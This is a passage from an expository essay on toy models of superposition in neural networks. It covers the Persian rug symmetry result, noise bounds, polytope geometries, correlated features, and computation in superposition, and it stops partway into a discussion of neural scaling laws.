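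### A large network with identical features

Cowsik and colleagues gave every feature the same importance and the same density p. They studied the large-size limit, in which the number of features n and the number of dimensions m grow together with their ratio fixed. Since p is also fixed, the average number of active features, pn, grows with n.

Unlike the original network, theirs can use different matrices to compress the input and to expand it again. If M is the product of the two, the output is

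x′ = ReLU(Mx + b)

The entry Mᵢⱼ measures how strongly feature j affects output i. The diagonal entries carry each feature's own signal, and the other entries in each row carry interference. M is an n × n matrix, but its rank is at most m because the features pass through only m dimensions.

The features are interchangeable in the data. Relabelling them would not change a perfectly symmetric M. Trained matrices lack this exact symmetry because their off-diagonal entries look like random noise, but every row has nearly the same statistics. With 512 features and a density of 4.5 per cent, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases −0.18 ± 0.01. The total strength of the interference varied from row to row in small networks, but this variation had almost disappeared at 8,192 features.

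With these two values and no noise, the network outputs 1.29x − 0.18 for an active feature with value x. The output is zero when x is below about 0.14, exactly right at 0.62 and slightly too high above that. The negative bias keeps weak interference from registering on inactive features, and the enlarged diagonal restores most of what the bias subtracts from active ones.

### Why the noise becomes Gaussian

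Let a be the common diagonal value and b the common bias. Before the ReLU, output i receives

a xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ + b = a(xᵢ + νᵢ) + b

where νᵢ is the interference divided by a. Dropping the subscript gives the expected loss for a single feature:

L = E[(x − ReLU(a(x + ν) + b))²]

ν still depends on every weight in the row, but it is a sum of many independent contributions, one from each other feature. If none of them dominates, the central limit theorem applies and ν approximately follows a Gaussian distribution, which is fully described by its mean and standard deviation. The bias can cancel the mean, which leaves only the standard deviation σ. Under this approximation, two rows with different weights give the same loss if they have the same a, b and σ.

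To check that no few weights dominate, Cowsik and colleagues calculated this ratio for every row:

Λ = Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|³ / (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ²)^(3/2)

The sums leave out the diagonal. Λ equals 1 if a single weight produces all the interference, and about 1/√n if all the weights are equally large. Its largest value across all rows fell towards zero as the networks grew.

Many features must also be active at once. Even if a row has thousands of small weights, the interference is a single term when only one other feature is active, so nothing averages out. For weights of similar size, the distance from a bell curve shrinks roughly as 1/√(pn). The argument therefore needs the expected number of active features, pn, to be large, and a large n does not guarantee this.

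### The least possible noise

A network can choose a and b freely, but σ has a minimum because M has limited rank. Rescale M so that its diagonal entries are all 1. The bound then takes four steps:

1. The diagonal entries add up to n, and so do the eigenvalues of M, of which at most m differ from zero.
2. If m numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/m. The squares of all the entries of M add up to at least as much.
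3. The diagonal accounts for n of this total, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least n/m − 1 in an average row.
4. Each input has variance p/3 − p²/4, which multiplies this sum.

The result is

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

At a density of 4.5 per cent with four features per dimension, σ is at least 0.21, which is considerable relative to the average active value of 0.5.

M reaches the bound when it is symmetric and its nonzero eigenvalues are equal. The feature directions then form a tight frame, a set of vectors that covers every direction of the space equally. There are many tight frames, and Cowsik and colleagues built theirs from a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to each other. They picked m of its n columns, multiplied the resulting matrix by its transpose and divided by m. Plotted as an image, the matrix for 256 features in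 40 dimensions looks like an ornate carpet, which gave the paper its title. After they tuned a and b, the loss with this matrix matched that of trained networks over a range of ratios m/n.

This is a much better test of irrelevance than comparing several trained networks, which might share some hidden structure that training always produces. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on networks with 10,000 features. They fixed all the feature directions at random and trained only two numbers, a common length and a common bias. The loss followed the same trend as in fully trained networks. Random directions do not quite reach the bound, because their noise variance is too high by a factor of about 1/(1 − m/n), but the excess is small when features far outnumber dimensions.

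### How the loss depends on density

If m/n is much smaller than p, the noise is much larger than the signal. The network then does best by outputting almost nothing, and the loss per feature is about p/3, the same as for dropping every feature.

If m/n is much larger than p but still small, σ² is about pn/3m, and errors come mainly from active features. A feature is active with probability p, and its squared error is then of order σ², so the loss per feature is of order p²n/m, up to a logarithmic factor. The logarithm appears in the upper bound because inactive features far outnumber active ones, so the bias has to be several times σ to keep noise out of the inactive features' outputs.

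These are the same powers of p that the two-feature calculation gave for dropping a feature and for sharing a dimension. Apart from the logarithm, the scaling stays the same when the model grows from two features to thousands, even though the interference now comes from many features at once. Cowsik and colleagues also proved that no other function applied separately to each output can improve on p²n/m by more than a constant factor, again ignoring logarithms, so the exact shape of the ReLU is also irrelevant at this level of precision.

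### Identical features that end up unequal

The symmetry may not hold everywhere, since Guo and colleagues found that narrow networks store only some of their features even when all the features are alike.

According to their approximate theory, this happens below a critical width proportional to E log(n/E), where E = pn is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives about 265. The trained networks stored every feature at widths of about 350 and above.

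This is hard to reconcile with *The Persian Rug*, which reports that symmetry emerges at every density and ratio as n grows. Dividing the formula by n gives a critical ratio m/n of about p log(1/p), which is about 0.14 at a density of 4.5 per cent and does not shrink as n grows. Guo and colleagues use one matrix for both steps while Cowsik and colleagues use two, and their training procedures also differ, but neither paper explains the discrepancy. The two papers agree on how the loss scales. However, well below the critical width, the loss is close to that of dropping every feature, so it is weak evidence of how the network arranges the few features it stores.

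This split between stored and unstored features complicates the irrelevance claim but does not refute it. Lengths and biases are nearly equal within each group, so describing the network requires one more number, the fraction of features stored.

A small deviation from Gaussian noise is more of a problem. In networks with an average of ten active features, Guo and colleagues found that the noise became skewed as m/n increased, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian has. Only large positive values pass through the ReLU and produce nonzero outputs for inactive features. Since the variance was already at its minimum, training had lowered the loss by changing the shape of the noise. A formula that uses only σ therefore slightly overestimates the loss. The skew disappears as m/n goes to zero.

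### Polygons in two dimensions

In very small networks, the exact arrangement of the weights matters a great deal. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analysed networks with two dimensions on data in which exactly one feature is active on each input. Interference at an output then always comes from a single other feature, so there are no contributions from multiple features to average out.

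"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" derives an exact formula for the loss and looks for its critical points, where the slope is zero in every direction. Regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points. For more than eight features, the paper conjectures that a polygon containing all of them is a critical point only if the number of features is a multiple of four. If that is right, the exact number of features still matters in these larger models.

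The comparison below covers three of the arrangements for six features. The square's loss is easy to check by hand because the network gets four features exactly right and outputs zero for the other two.

| Arrangement | Features stored | Squared length of each direction | Bias | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 1.37 | −0.28 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 1.74 | −0.62 | 0.048 |

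The squared length corresponds to *a* in the large network, and the two polygons with crowded features also combine a stronger signal with a negative bias. But someone who knew only this could not predict which polygons exist.

Chen and colleagues also found transitions between polygons, which depend on the number of training examples N and not on the size of the network. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the data assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights. The probability of an arrangement is highest where its free energy is lowest, and the free energy is approximately

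N × loss + λ log N + constant

Here λ measures how complex the arrangement is, roughly by counting how many parameters it fixes. λ is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. The pentagon has the lower free energy when there are few examples because it is simpler, but as examples are added, the hexagon's lower loss eventually outweighs its complexity. In theory this switch happens at about 600 examples, and in samples from the distribution it happened between 600 and 700.

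Under ordinary training, by contrast, networks that started near a square often stayed at one loss for a while and then dropped suddenly to a lower one, and some reached the pentagon. None went from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss. So the outcome in these networks depends on the number of features, the amount of data and the path training takes.

### Do the polytopes survive in large networks?

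The shapes that Elhage and colleagues first observed have more in common with the Persian rug than they appear to, because they are small tight frames. A lemma in *Spectral Superposition* (2026) shows that if n directions of length 1 form a tight frame in m dimensions, each feature has dimensionality m/n. This gives the fractions around which features cluster in trained networks, such as 2/5 for the pentagon.

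The cube and the square antiprism both have eight corners in three dimensions and a dimensionality of 3/8. They also have the same total squared overlap, and hence the same σ, but only the antiprism is stable. So in three dimensions, σ does not determine which arrangement is stable.

Such distinctions can persist in a large network, as the antipodal pair shows. Suppose there are twice as many features as dimensions and the network stores them all in antipodal pairs. By the two-feature formula, the loss is p²/6 per feature, however many pairs there are. At this ratio, the Persian rug has the same a and the same σ², which is about p/3 when p is small. Gaussian noise with that variance produces a loss of at least about p²/3, twice that of the pairs. The pairs do better because their interference is never positive, so the ReLU removes all of it from inactive outputs.

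So a large network can benefit from a special arrangement of its weights. The central limit theorem does not apply to the pairs, because one weight produces all the interference in each row and Λ is 1. The claim that only a, b and σ matter therefore holds for weights with small Λ. Large networks end up with such weights, but that is an observation about training. Cowsik and colleagues found that at low densities, interference was concentrated in relatively few weights in small networks but spread out in large ones. This suggests that the polytopes become less prominent as networks grow at a fixed density. If so, the reason may be that training is unlikely to pair up thousands of features correctly, since the polytopes do not always have a higher loss.

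Having many dimensions does not seem to be enough to remove the polytopes. Elhage and colleagues still found them with 400 features in 30 dimensions. Guo and colleagues say they occur when the number of dimensions and the number of active features are both small, and the central-limit argument suggests that the number of active features is the important condition. If features became rarer as the network grew, so that only one or two were ever active together, the polytopes might persist at any size. Nobody appears to have tested this. Guo and colleagues did train networks with 10,000 features and an average of one active, but they report the lengths of the directions, not the shapes they form.

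Recent mathematical work does not settle the question either. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study when a network's on features can be identified exactly, given that each feature is either on or off. They prove that for tight frames without large overlaps, this is almost always possible when up to about m/log n randomly chosen features are on. The theorem uses only summary properties of the weights, such as their largest overlap, which supports the claim that individual weights cease to matter.

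If the network has to succeed on *every* combination of active features, it can handle far fewer, on the order of √m, and the arrangement of the weights matters more. For example, an especially regular tight frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions can recover any three active features, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues show it recovering one particular set of six. Random weights have a guarantee that is weaker by a factor that depends on the logarithm of n. The claim that individual weights cease to matter therefore applies to typical inputs, and networks with the same average loss can still differ on unusual ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues take the weights as given, however, and do not analyse which ones training finds.

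*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on the best possible loss for a variant that has no bias and uses an odd power instead of the ReLU. With a cube and very sparse features, the best weights reduce the loss by an amount of order pm³, compared with pm for any weights without superposition. The proof works with any arrangement of directions whose overlaps are all small. But the bounds ignore constant factors, so they would miss a difference like the factor of two between antipodal pairs and the Persian rug in the example above.

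Shi and colleagues write in their survey that geometric bounds of this kind limit the possible arrangements but do not predict which one training produces.

### Does this meet Batterman and Rice's standard?

Batterman and Rice ask for a demonstration that details are irrelevant, and *The Persian Rug* contains one. Unlike a list of robustness checks, the demonstration explains why individual weights stop mattering and covers every set of weights that meets its conditions, including many that nobody has trained or built. Even the polytopes help, because they show what happens when a condition fails.

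This demonstration is limited, though. The central limit theorem can be written as a renormalization flow, but here only the distribution of the noise at one output flows to a fixed point. No step turns a network into a smaller one, and no fixed point represents a network with superposition. The noise belongs to the same universality class as sums of coin tosses and die rolls, so we learn very little from this about networks in particular.

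The argument might still apply to a language model if many of its features are active at once, the features are roughly independent, and no small group of them dominates the interference. Researchers could check these conditions. If they hold, they would explain why the details of the overlaps do not matter. Whether depth, attention or next-word prediction matters would remain open, because the demonstration compares toy networks only with each other.

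It also concerns a different phase diagram from the original, because identical features leave no importance axis. The remaining variables are the density and the ratio m/n. A feature that a narrow network leaves out is as important as the ones it stores.

### What a result for unequal features would look like

Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others but kept their importance equal. They measured the share h of the m dimensions that each feature occupies, defined so that the shares add up to m. More frequent features occupied larger shares and received less interference. In one test, the most frequent feature was about five times as common as the average. The approximate theory correctly predicted which way the lengths, biases and shares would change but overestimated the size of the changes.

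Three numbers, a, b and σ, describe the network when all features are alike. This suggests that in the general case, where features differ, three functions would describe it, giving a, b and σ for a feature of any importance I and density p. Individual weights would be irrelevant if they affected the loss only through these functions.

The features would still compete for dimensions. Write ℓ(p, h) for the unweighted loss of a feature with density p and share h. If the overall noise level is held fixed, the network has to minimize Σ Iᵢ ℓ(pᵢ, hᵢ) while the shares add up to m. At the best allocation, every feature that shares dimensions satisfies

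−Iᵢ ∂ℓ/∂h = μ

with the same μ for all of them. One can think of μ as the price of a dimension. The network drops a feature if no share of a dimension would reduce the loss enough to justify this price. The rest of the network would then affect a feature only through μ and the noise level, and these two numbers would fix the boundary between storing and dropping on a plot of importance against density. That would recover something like the original phase diagram for large networks.

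Shi and colleagues describe a simpler toy model by Adam Scherlis and colleagues, with a quadratic objective, in which a condition of this kind determines the allocation of dimensions. The most important features get their own dimensions, the least important get none, and those in between can share. Features can share only if their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of their values are, is above 3. A feature that equals plus or minus one with probability p, and zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it can share only if p is below one third.

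Two problems make it hard to extend this to the ReLU network. If a few features are much more frequent than the rest, they may produce most of the interference, and then the noise will not be Gaussian. Guo and colleagues also point out that trained networks do not spread their overlaps evenly, because frequent features tend to have small and nearly equal overlaps with one another. The noise on a feature therefore depends on which other features it overlaps with, so a single overall noise level cannot describe it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner believe that their methods extend to features of unequal importance, but they have not proved it. Even with a proof, bounds that ignore constant factors could not locate the boundary precisely.

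A convincing test would repeat the Persian rug experiment with unequal features. Researchers could measure a, b and σ as functions of importance and density in one large trained network, build weights by hand that match those functions but are otherwise unrelated to the trained weights, and compare the losses. They could also use μ and the noise level to predict which features a network will drop when it trains on a new mixture of importances.

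## Whether the phase diagram survives other data, losses and tasks

Most of the toy networks so far have used idealized data, in which features occur independently, and an easy task, which is to copy the input with a squared-error loss. Physicists found the limits of the fluid's universality class by building lattice gases that lacked one property at a time, and researchers have now altered enough toy models to attempt something similar. Each change can separately affect superposition itself, the boundaries in the phase diagram, and the shapes that features form.

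### Removing the bias

The mildest change is to remove the bias. In the two-feature network, as Gerraty found, a solution with two equal weights can then have the lowest loss where features are dense. With W = [1/√2, 1/√2], both outputs are (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each is off by half the difference between the features, and the expected loss is

(1 + I)(p/6 − p²/8)

At equal importance and a density of 0.9, this comes to 0.0975, compared with 0.27 for the antipodal solution and 0.30 for ignoring a feature. Tom McGrath also reported this solution in his comment on "Toy Models of Superposition", and Shi and colleagues give his name for it, the "confused feature" regime. The name fits because the network can't distinguish one active feature from the other.

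Averaging the features in this way beats the antipodal solution at every density above 4/7, whatever the importance. For I up to 1, it beats ignoring feature 2 when

p > 4(1 − I) / (3(1 + I))

A network without a bias therefore has a fourth region in the dense part of its phase diagram. Three of the four regions meet at the point I = 0.4, p = 4/7, where ignoring feature 2, averaging and the antipodal pair all have the same loss.

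Restoring the bias removes the fourth region, because ignoring feature 2 then gives a loss of only I(p/3 − p²/4). Averaging gives a loss of ((1 + I)/2)(p/3 − p²/4), which a bias can't reduce because the errors already average zero. Averaging is therefore worse whenever I is below 1 and ties at I = 1. The ReLU has no effect on the averaging solution, and a linear network with a bias can do no better here than keep the more important feature.

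When features are sparse, superposition occurs with or without a bias, the features still form antipodal pairs, and the phase boundary moves only slightly. The bias matters when features are dense, which they probably aren't in language models.

### Unequal frequencies and conditional importance

Suppose that the two features have different densities, p₁ and p₂. Ignoring feature 2 costs Ip₂/3 and the antipodal pair costs (1 + I)p₁p₂/6. The density of feature 2 cancels, and for I up to 1 sharing wins when

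p₁ < 2I/(1 + I)

So it makes no difference how rare the less important feature is, because making it rarer reduces the benefit of storing it and the number of collisions in the same proportion.

In larger networks, rarity does matter. Guo and colleagues found that when features differ in frequency, a network stores the most frequent ones first and the rarest last. Making the frequencies more unequal increased the width needed to store every feature, although it lowered the loss. The difference from the two-feature case probably comes from positive interference. An antipodal pair produces none, so the ReLU keeps the output of an inactive feature at exactly zero. In more crowded arrangements, some interference is positive and can cause false readings of inactive features, and a rare feature is inactive on nearly every input. This would also explain why a feature dropped out of the pentagon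 once it was about two and a half times rarer than the others. Superposition still occurs when frequencies are moderately unequal, but the boundary moves and the stored features no longer have equal lengths.

The toy model's loss also weights a feature's errors equally on every input, whereas in a language model the weight presumably depends on context. Two extreme cases of the two-feature model show how much this conditional importance can matter.

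One alternative loss counts an error on a feature only when that feature is active, so false readings of absent features add nothing to the loss. Even a network without a ReLU should then use superposition. With W = [1, 1], each output is x₁ + x₂, which is wrong about an active feature only when the other is active too. The loss is (1 + I)p²/3, which is below the loss from ignoring feature 2 when p < I/(1 + I). Under the ordinary loss, a linear network never does better by using superposition.

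In the other case, errors on feature 2 count only when feature 1 is also active. For example, a feature for which sport somebody plays might affect the next word only if the text is about athletes. The loss from ignoring feature 2 falls to Ip²/3, while the loss from the antipodal pair is still (1 + I)p²/6. Both losses scale as p², so greater sparsity doesn't favor sharing a dimension, and for I below 1 ignoring feature 2 gives the lower loss at every density. The sport feature might still share a dimension with a feature unrelated to athletes.

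### Features that occur together

The earlier comparison for correlated features, between an antipodal pair and ignoring a feature, depended on c, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. It left out the solution where both features point in the same direction. The table adds this solution for two features that are either on or off, each with density p, in a network without a bias.

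| Solution | Loss | Loss divided by p, at I = 1 and c = 0.1 | Loss divided by p, at I = 1 and c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore feature 2 | Ip | 1 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair | (1 + I)cp | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Same direction | (1 + I)(1 − c)p/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

All three losses are proportional to p, so density no longer affects which is smallest. At equal importance, the antipodal pair is best when c is below 1/3, and a common direction is best above that. The original diagram could use density as an axis because independent features have c = p, so making them rarer also lowered c.

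A common direction looked like confusion when the features were independent, but it is a good choice when they are correlated, and it is exact when they always occur together. The region of the phase diagram where features share a direction remains when the network has a bias. At equal importance, such a network does better with a common direction than by ignoring a feature whenever c exceeds p, that is, when the features are positively correlated.

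### Interference that helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in real text. Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each of about 1.6 million training inputs covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for every word that appears in them and a 0 for every other word. The network is the original one, with a bias and a ReLU, and all words have equal importance.

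Before the ReLU, the output for word i is

‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

The middle term is interference. With independent features it is noise, and the network has to keep it small or filter it out. But if the words whose directions overlap with word i's tend to appear alongside it, the interference is evidence that word i is present. In the limiting case, the data vary in only m independent directions, and a linear network with m dimensions can reproduce them perfectly. The interference on word i then equals (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, which is the part of xᵢ missing from the word's own term because its direction is shorter than unit length.

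The word "Beatles" shows how helpful interference and filtering work together. The network hardly reconstructs the word when it appears alone. In real passages, the network captures more than half of the variance in whether the word appears, and the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation samples that contain it. When related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false positive.

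In this arrangement, words that appear with similar words get similar directions, which produces shapes quite unlike polygons. With 200 dimensions, the words form clusters by subject, such as sports or proper names. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and in a network with 1,000 dimensions the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues recovered the months accurately (an R² of 0.98) with a decoder that has no ReLU, even though no two months were at right angles. They call this linear superposition.

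The older kind of superposition persists. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed the test for linear superposition at an R² threshold of 0.5, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The remaining words presumably fell below the threshold either way.

The size of the bottleneck also matters. Prieto and colleagues made artificial data with twelve features whose correlations follow a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it used antipodal pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension. The same data can therefore produce the new geometry, the original one or no superposition.

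Weight decay shifts the balance towards the new geometry. It is a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and developers commonly use it in training language models. Storing n features at full length and filtering the interference requires a sum of about n. Projecting the data onto their m strongest directions requires only m, which is 200 instead of 10,000 in the smallest of these text networks. As this predicts, the clusters that had faded at 800 dimensions came back when the authors added weight decay. (Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore use weight decay as a dial for the amount of superposition in their work on scaling.)

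Clusters and circles appeared again with a second collection of web text. They also developed in a two-layer transformer, the architecture that language models use, when it was trained to report which words had appeared so far in a passage. This network is closer to a language model than the toy model is, because it has attention and learns its own internal representation, but its task is still a kind of copying.

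Circles can also form without correlated features. Networks trained to add numbers modulo 113 arrange the numbers in circles, although no two numbers are correlated in the training data. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to the network's use of sines and cosines in its calculations. In a similar network that learned the relative positions of American cities, they kept only the two directions that encode map coordinates and replaced the rest with average values, and accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 per cent. Finding a circle of months in a language model is therefore not enough to show that it comes from months appearing together.

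Correlation also determines which features become neighbours. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained networks from different starting weights and compared the overlaps between their features. For six features in two dimensions, the average agreement between networks was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when correlations linked all of them. For 90 features in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.80. The features are interchangeable unless correlations distinguish them, and chance determines which interchangeable features end up side by side.

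This may be why two kinds of correlation have had such different effects. The clustering that Guo and colleagues tested kept the features interchangeable, and it did not remove their transition. Correlations in text single out particular pairs and groups of features, so they break the symmetry that the solution for large networks of identical features relied on. In a magnet, changing the symmetry usually changes the universality class. Nobody has shown that the same happens here, but it would be risky to assume that results for interchangeable features apply to words.

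### A different target and other nonlinearities

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, kept the features independent and changed the task. Their network has to output a single number, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ sets the importance of feature i. It has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The loss is still the squared error. For features with mean zero and variance one, it averages

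(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where k is the kurtosis, which has to be above 3 for features to share dimensions.

This follows from the formula, which has the same form as the loss of the purely linear copying network. At k = 3 its two sums have equal weight, as in that network, so sharing has no benefit. Sparser features have a higher kurtosis, which makes a badly stored feature add more to the loss relative to interference.

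When the kurtosis k is above 3, a feature's treatment depends on how its v compares with λ, the loss reduction needed to justify using a dimension. The network ignores features with v below 2λ/(k − 1), gives features with v above λ a dimension each, and stores those in between in shared dimensions. If active values are uniform between −a and a, the kurtosis is 1.8/p, where p is the density. At a density of 0.05, the kurtosis is 36 and the upper boundary for sharing is more than 17 times the lower one. The range shrinks as density rises and closes at p = 0.6.

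So superposition and the three regions still appear after a considerable change. Scherlis and colleagues also trained both the squaring network and the original copying network with quadratic, ReLU and GELU (a smoothed relative of ReLU) nonlinearities. All the diagrams had the same general form, in which dense features were either ignored or had their own dimension, and sparser features could share one.

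The boundaries were less stable. With six features in three dimensions, the copying network kept a feature in superposition even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than all the others. The squaring network gave such a feature its own dimension, as did the copying network when it had five dimensions.

Even the type of transition differs between the squaring and copying networks. In the squaring network, a sparse feature's share of a dimension grows smoothly from zero to one as its importance rises. Only dense features' shares jump, and the line of jumps ends at k = 3, much as the line between liquid and gas ends at a critical point. Scherlis and colleagues found it unclear whether anything like critical exponents exists there. In the copying network, sparse features can change abruptly between arrangements, and their share stays close to 1/2 over a large region. A language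 model could therefore have a region of superposition without the first-order boundary that the two-feature calculation predicts.

None of the geometry survived. The copying network splits its features into small blocks, such as antipodal pairs and triangles, but the squaring network put all its shared features into one large block. In a large block, a feature's squared length has to be proportional to its share of a dimension, and the squaring network's loss favours that proportion anyway. Small blocks allow more freedom in the lengths, but each block must fill a whole number of dimensions. In the copying network, the freedom apparently lowers the loss more than the restriction raises it.

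This difference matters for interpreting a network's neurons. With small blocks, one can choose axes so that each neuron mixes only a few features, but with one large block every neuron mixes many.

### Computing instead of copying

Elhage and colleagues designed the toy model to copy its input by storing features and retrieving them. The layers of a language model also compute new features from old ones, which takes much more width. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about networks with sparse inputs that are either on or off. Each output is the AND of a particular pair of inputs, so it is on only when both are on. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. But if a network design of fixed depth and precision must be able to compute any ordered list of d′ such ANDs, given the right weights, then d′ can grow no faster than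 m²/log m.

The argument rests on counting bits. A list of d′ outputs has d′! possible orders, and the weights must specify which one the network computes, which takes about d′ log d′ bits. An m × m matrix holds a number of bits proportional to m². A million one-bit weights, for example, could support at most about 68,000 outputs. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit.

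The limit applies to a design that must handle every possible list, and a single fixed function may need less. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues proved that one layer can compute the AND of every pair among d inputs with a width that grows only as the eighth power of log d, if few inputs are active at once. The result is strong for very large d but of little use otherwise, since the eighth power of log₂ d is about 25 billion when d is a million. Together, the proofs show that the relation between width and number of features depends heavily on the task, so a scaling law for storage may not apply to computation.

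In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about whether training finds such solutions. Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the design. The network encodes its 100 features as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a connection that bypasses the neurons adds this encoding to the output. The random directions overlap slightly, so every feature leaks into every other. In effect, the neurons had to compute ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leakage, and they lowered the loss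 by fitting M. The advantage disappeared when the researchers set M to zero and grew, up to a point, when they increased M. When they took a network trained with the leakage and trained it further without the leakage, its loss rose to that of the 50-feature solution.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the leakage and changed the loss. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) Under squared error, the network still learned only half of the 100 features. Trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all of them about equally well. The other exponents above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

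The trained network uses a code in which each feature activates five to seven neurons and each neuron serves ten to twelve features, and the readout approximately inverts this code. It hardly matters which neurons a feature uses. The authors designed their own code with small overlaps and chose only three numbers to turn it into weights, and its loss was 12 per cent above the trained network's. Networks without superposition had at least 26 times the trained network's loss. Individual weights seem to matter little here too, though the task is different and the network is much smaller than those with thousands of identical features.

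Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the fourth power because it penalizes large errors heavily. It also barely penalizes small ones, which may matter just as much. When features share neurons, an active feature leaks a little into the outputs of dozens of inactive features. Under squared error, a hundred errors of size 0.1 add as much to the loss as one error of size 1, but under the fourth power they add a hundredth as much. The copying network removes much of this leakage with a ReLU at its output. In the computing network the ReLUs come before the readout, so nothing filters the outputs, and superposition helps only if the loss penalizes small errors lightly.

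An experiment in *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) also fits this explanation. Newgas trained a network to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs among 100 inputs, typically with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. The experiment did not need a fourth power, but it weighted the loss so that the few pairs with an active input counted as much as the many pairs without one. This weighting also reduces the penalty for false readings on inactive pairs.

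In the resulting circuit, every neuron contributes to every output, and a neuron's input weights take just two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to which weight each input has. If the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs are active, neurons with two positive weights output 0.25 when both inputs are on, and the rest output zero. If the readout adds the outputs of the two classes whose input weights match and subtracts those of the two whose weights differ, the outputs cancel when only one input is on or both are off. The readout can therefore recover the AND from all the neurons together, although no single neuron computes it. Averaging over many neurons reduces the interference from other inputs.

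Training found a different solution from the one in Hänni and colleagues' proof, which uses sparse connections. The network kept the trained solution even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair. Networks can therefore share neurons even when they have enough not to, which counts against the view that superposition depends partly on having too few dimensions. That condition may hold for storing features but not for computing with them.

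### Which axes the diagram needs

Without an averaging step for networks, nobody can call a parameter relevant or irrelevant in the physicist's strict sense, but we can still ask which changes make superposition appear or disappear. As long as features are sparse and independent, changing the distribution of feature values, the bias or the choice among three common nonlinearities does not have this effect, and neither do moderate differences in how often features occur. These changes do move the boundaries, and changing the task can turn small polytopes into one large block. If there is a universality class here, its members share the tendency of sparse features to overlap, but not the position of the boundary, the type of transition or the shapes that features form.

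Two other parameters matter much more. One is how heavily the loss penalizes many small false readings relative to a few large misses, combined with how well the network can filter out the false readings. The original model set both by using squared error and a ReLU at the output. A language model has neither in quite that form.

The other is correlation, and the diagram does need it as an axis. For two features, the axis can be the probability c that one is active given that the other is, and the published diagram is the slice where c equals the density. Thousands of features have millions of such probabilities, so some summary has to replace them. A natural candidate is the share of the data's variance that lies in its m strongest directions. Interference would probably act as noise where this share is small, and clusters and circles would probably appear where it is large. Prieto and colleagues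 say that they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, and nobody appears to have drawn such a diagram. Until somebody does, measuring how sparse a language model's features are will not be enough to place the model on the phase diagram.

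## Whether large language models show the same large-scale behaviour

The best evidence that language models behave like toy models of superposition is how fast their loss falls as they get wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025) found that a toy network's loss is roughly inversely proportional to its width when it stores nearly all its features with overlap. They also found that the losses of four families of language models fall at almost the same rate. Nobody appears to have measured the boundaries in the phase diagram in a comparable way.

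### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues kept the original network, with its bias and ReLU, but gave every feature the same importance and let the features differ in frequency. Feature i is active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so all features are equally common at α = 0, while at α = 1 the tenth feature is a tenth as common as the first. Word frequencies in a text follow roughly the α = 1 pattern. Most of the networks had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and the largest had 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions.

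The authors set the amount of superposition with weight decay, the penalty on large weights, without changing the data. With enough weight decay, a network represents only about as many features as it has dimensions, which is weak superposition. They also reversed the sign of the weight decay, so that each step pushed every feature's direction towards length 1. The network then represented nearly all its features, with overlapping directions, which is strong superposition.

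Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out, and each of these adds an amount proportional to its frequency. If the network stores the m most frequent features perfectly, and there are far more features than dimensions, then for α above 1

L ∝ Σᵢ>ₘ i^(−α) ≈ m^(1 − α) / (α − 1)

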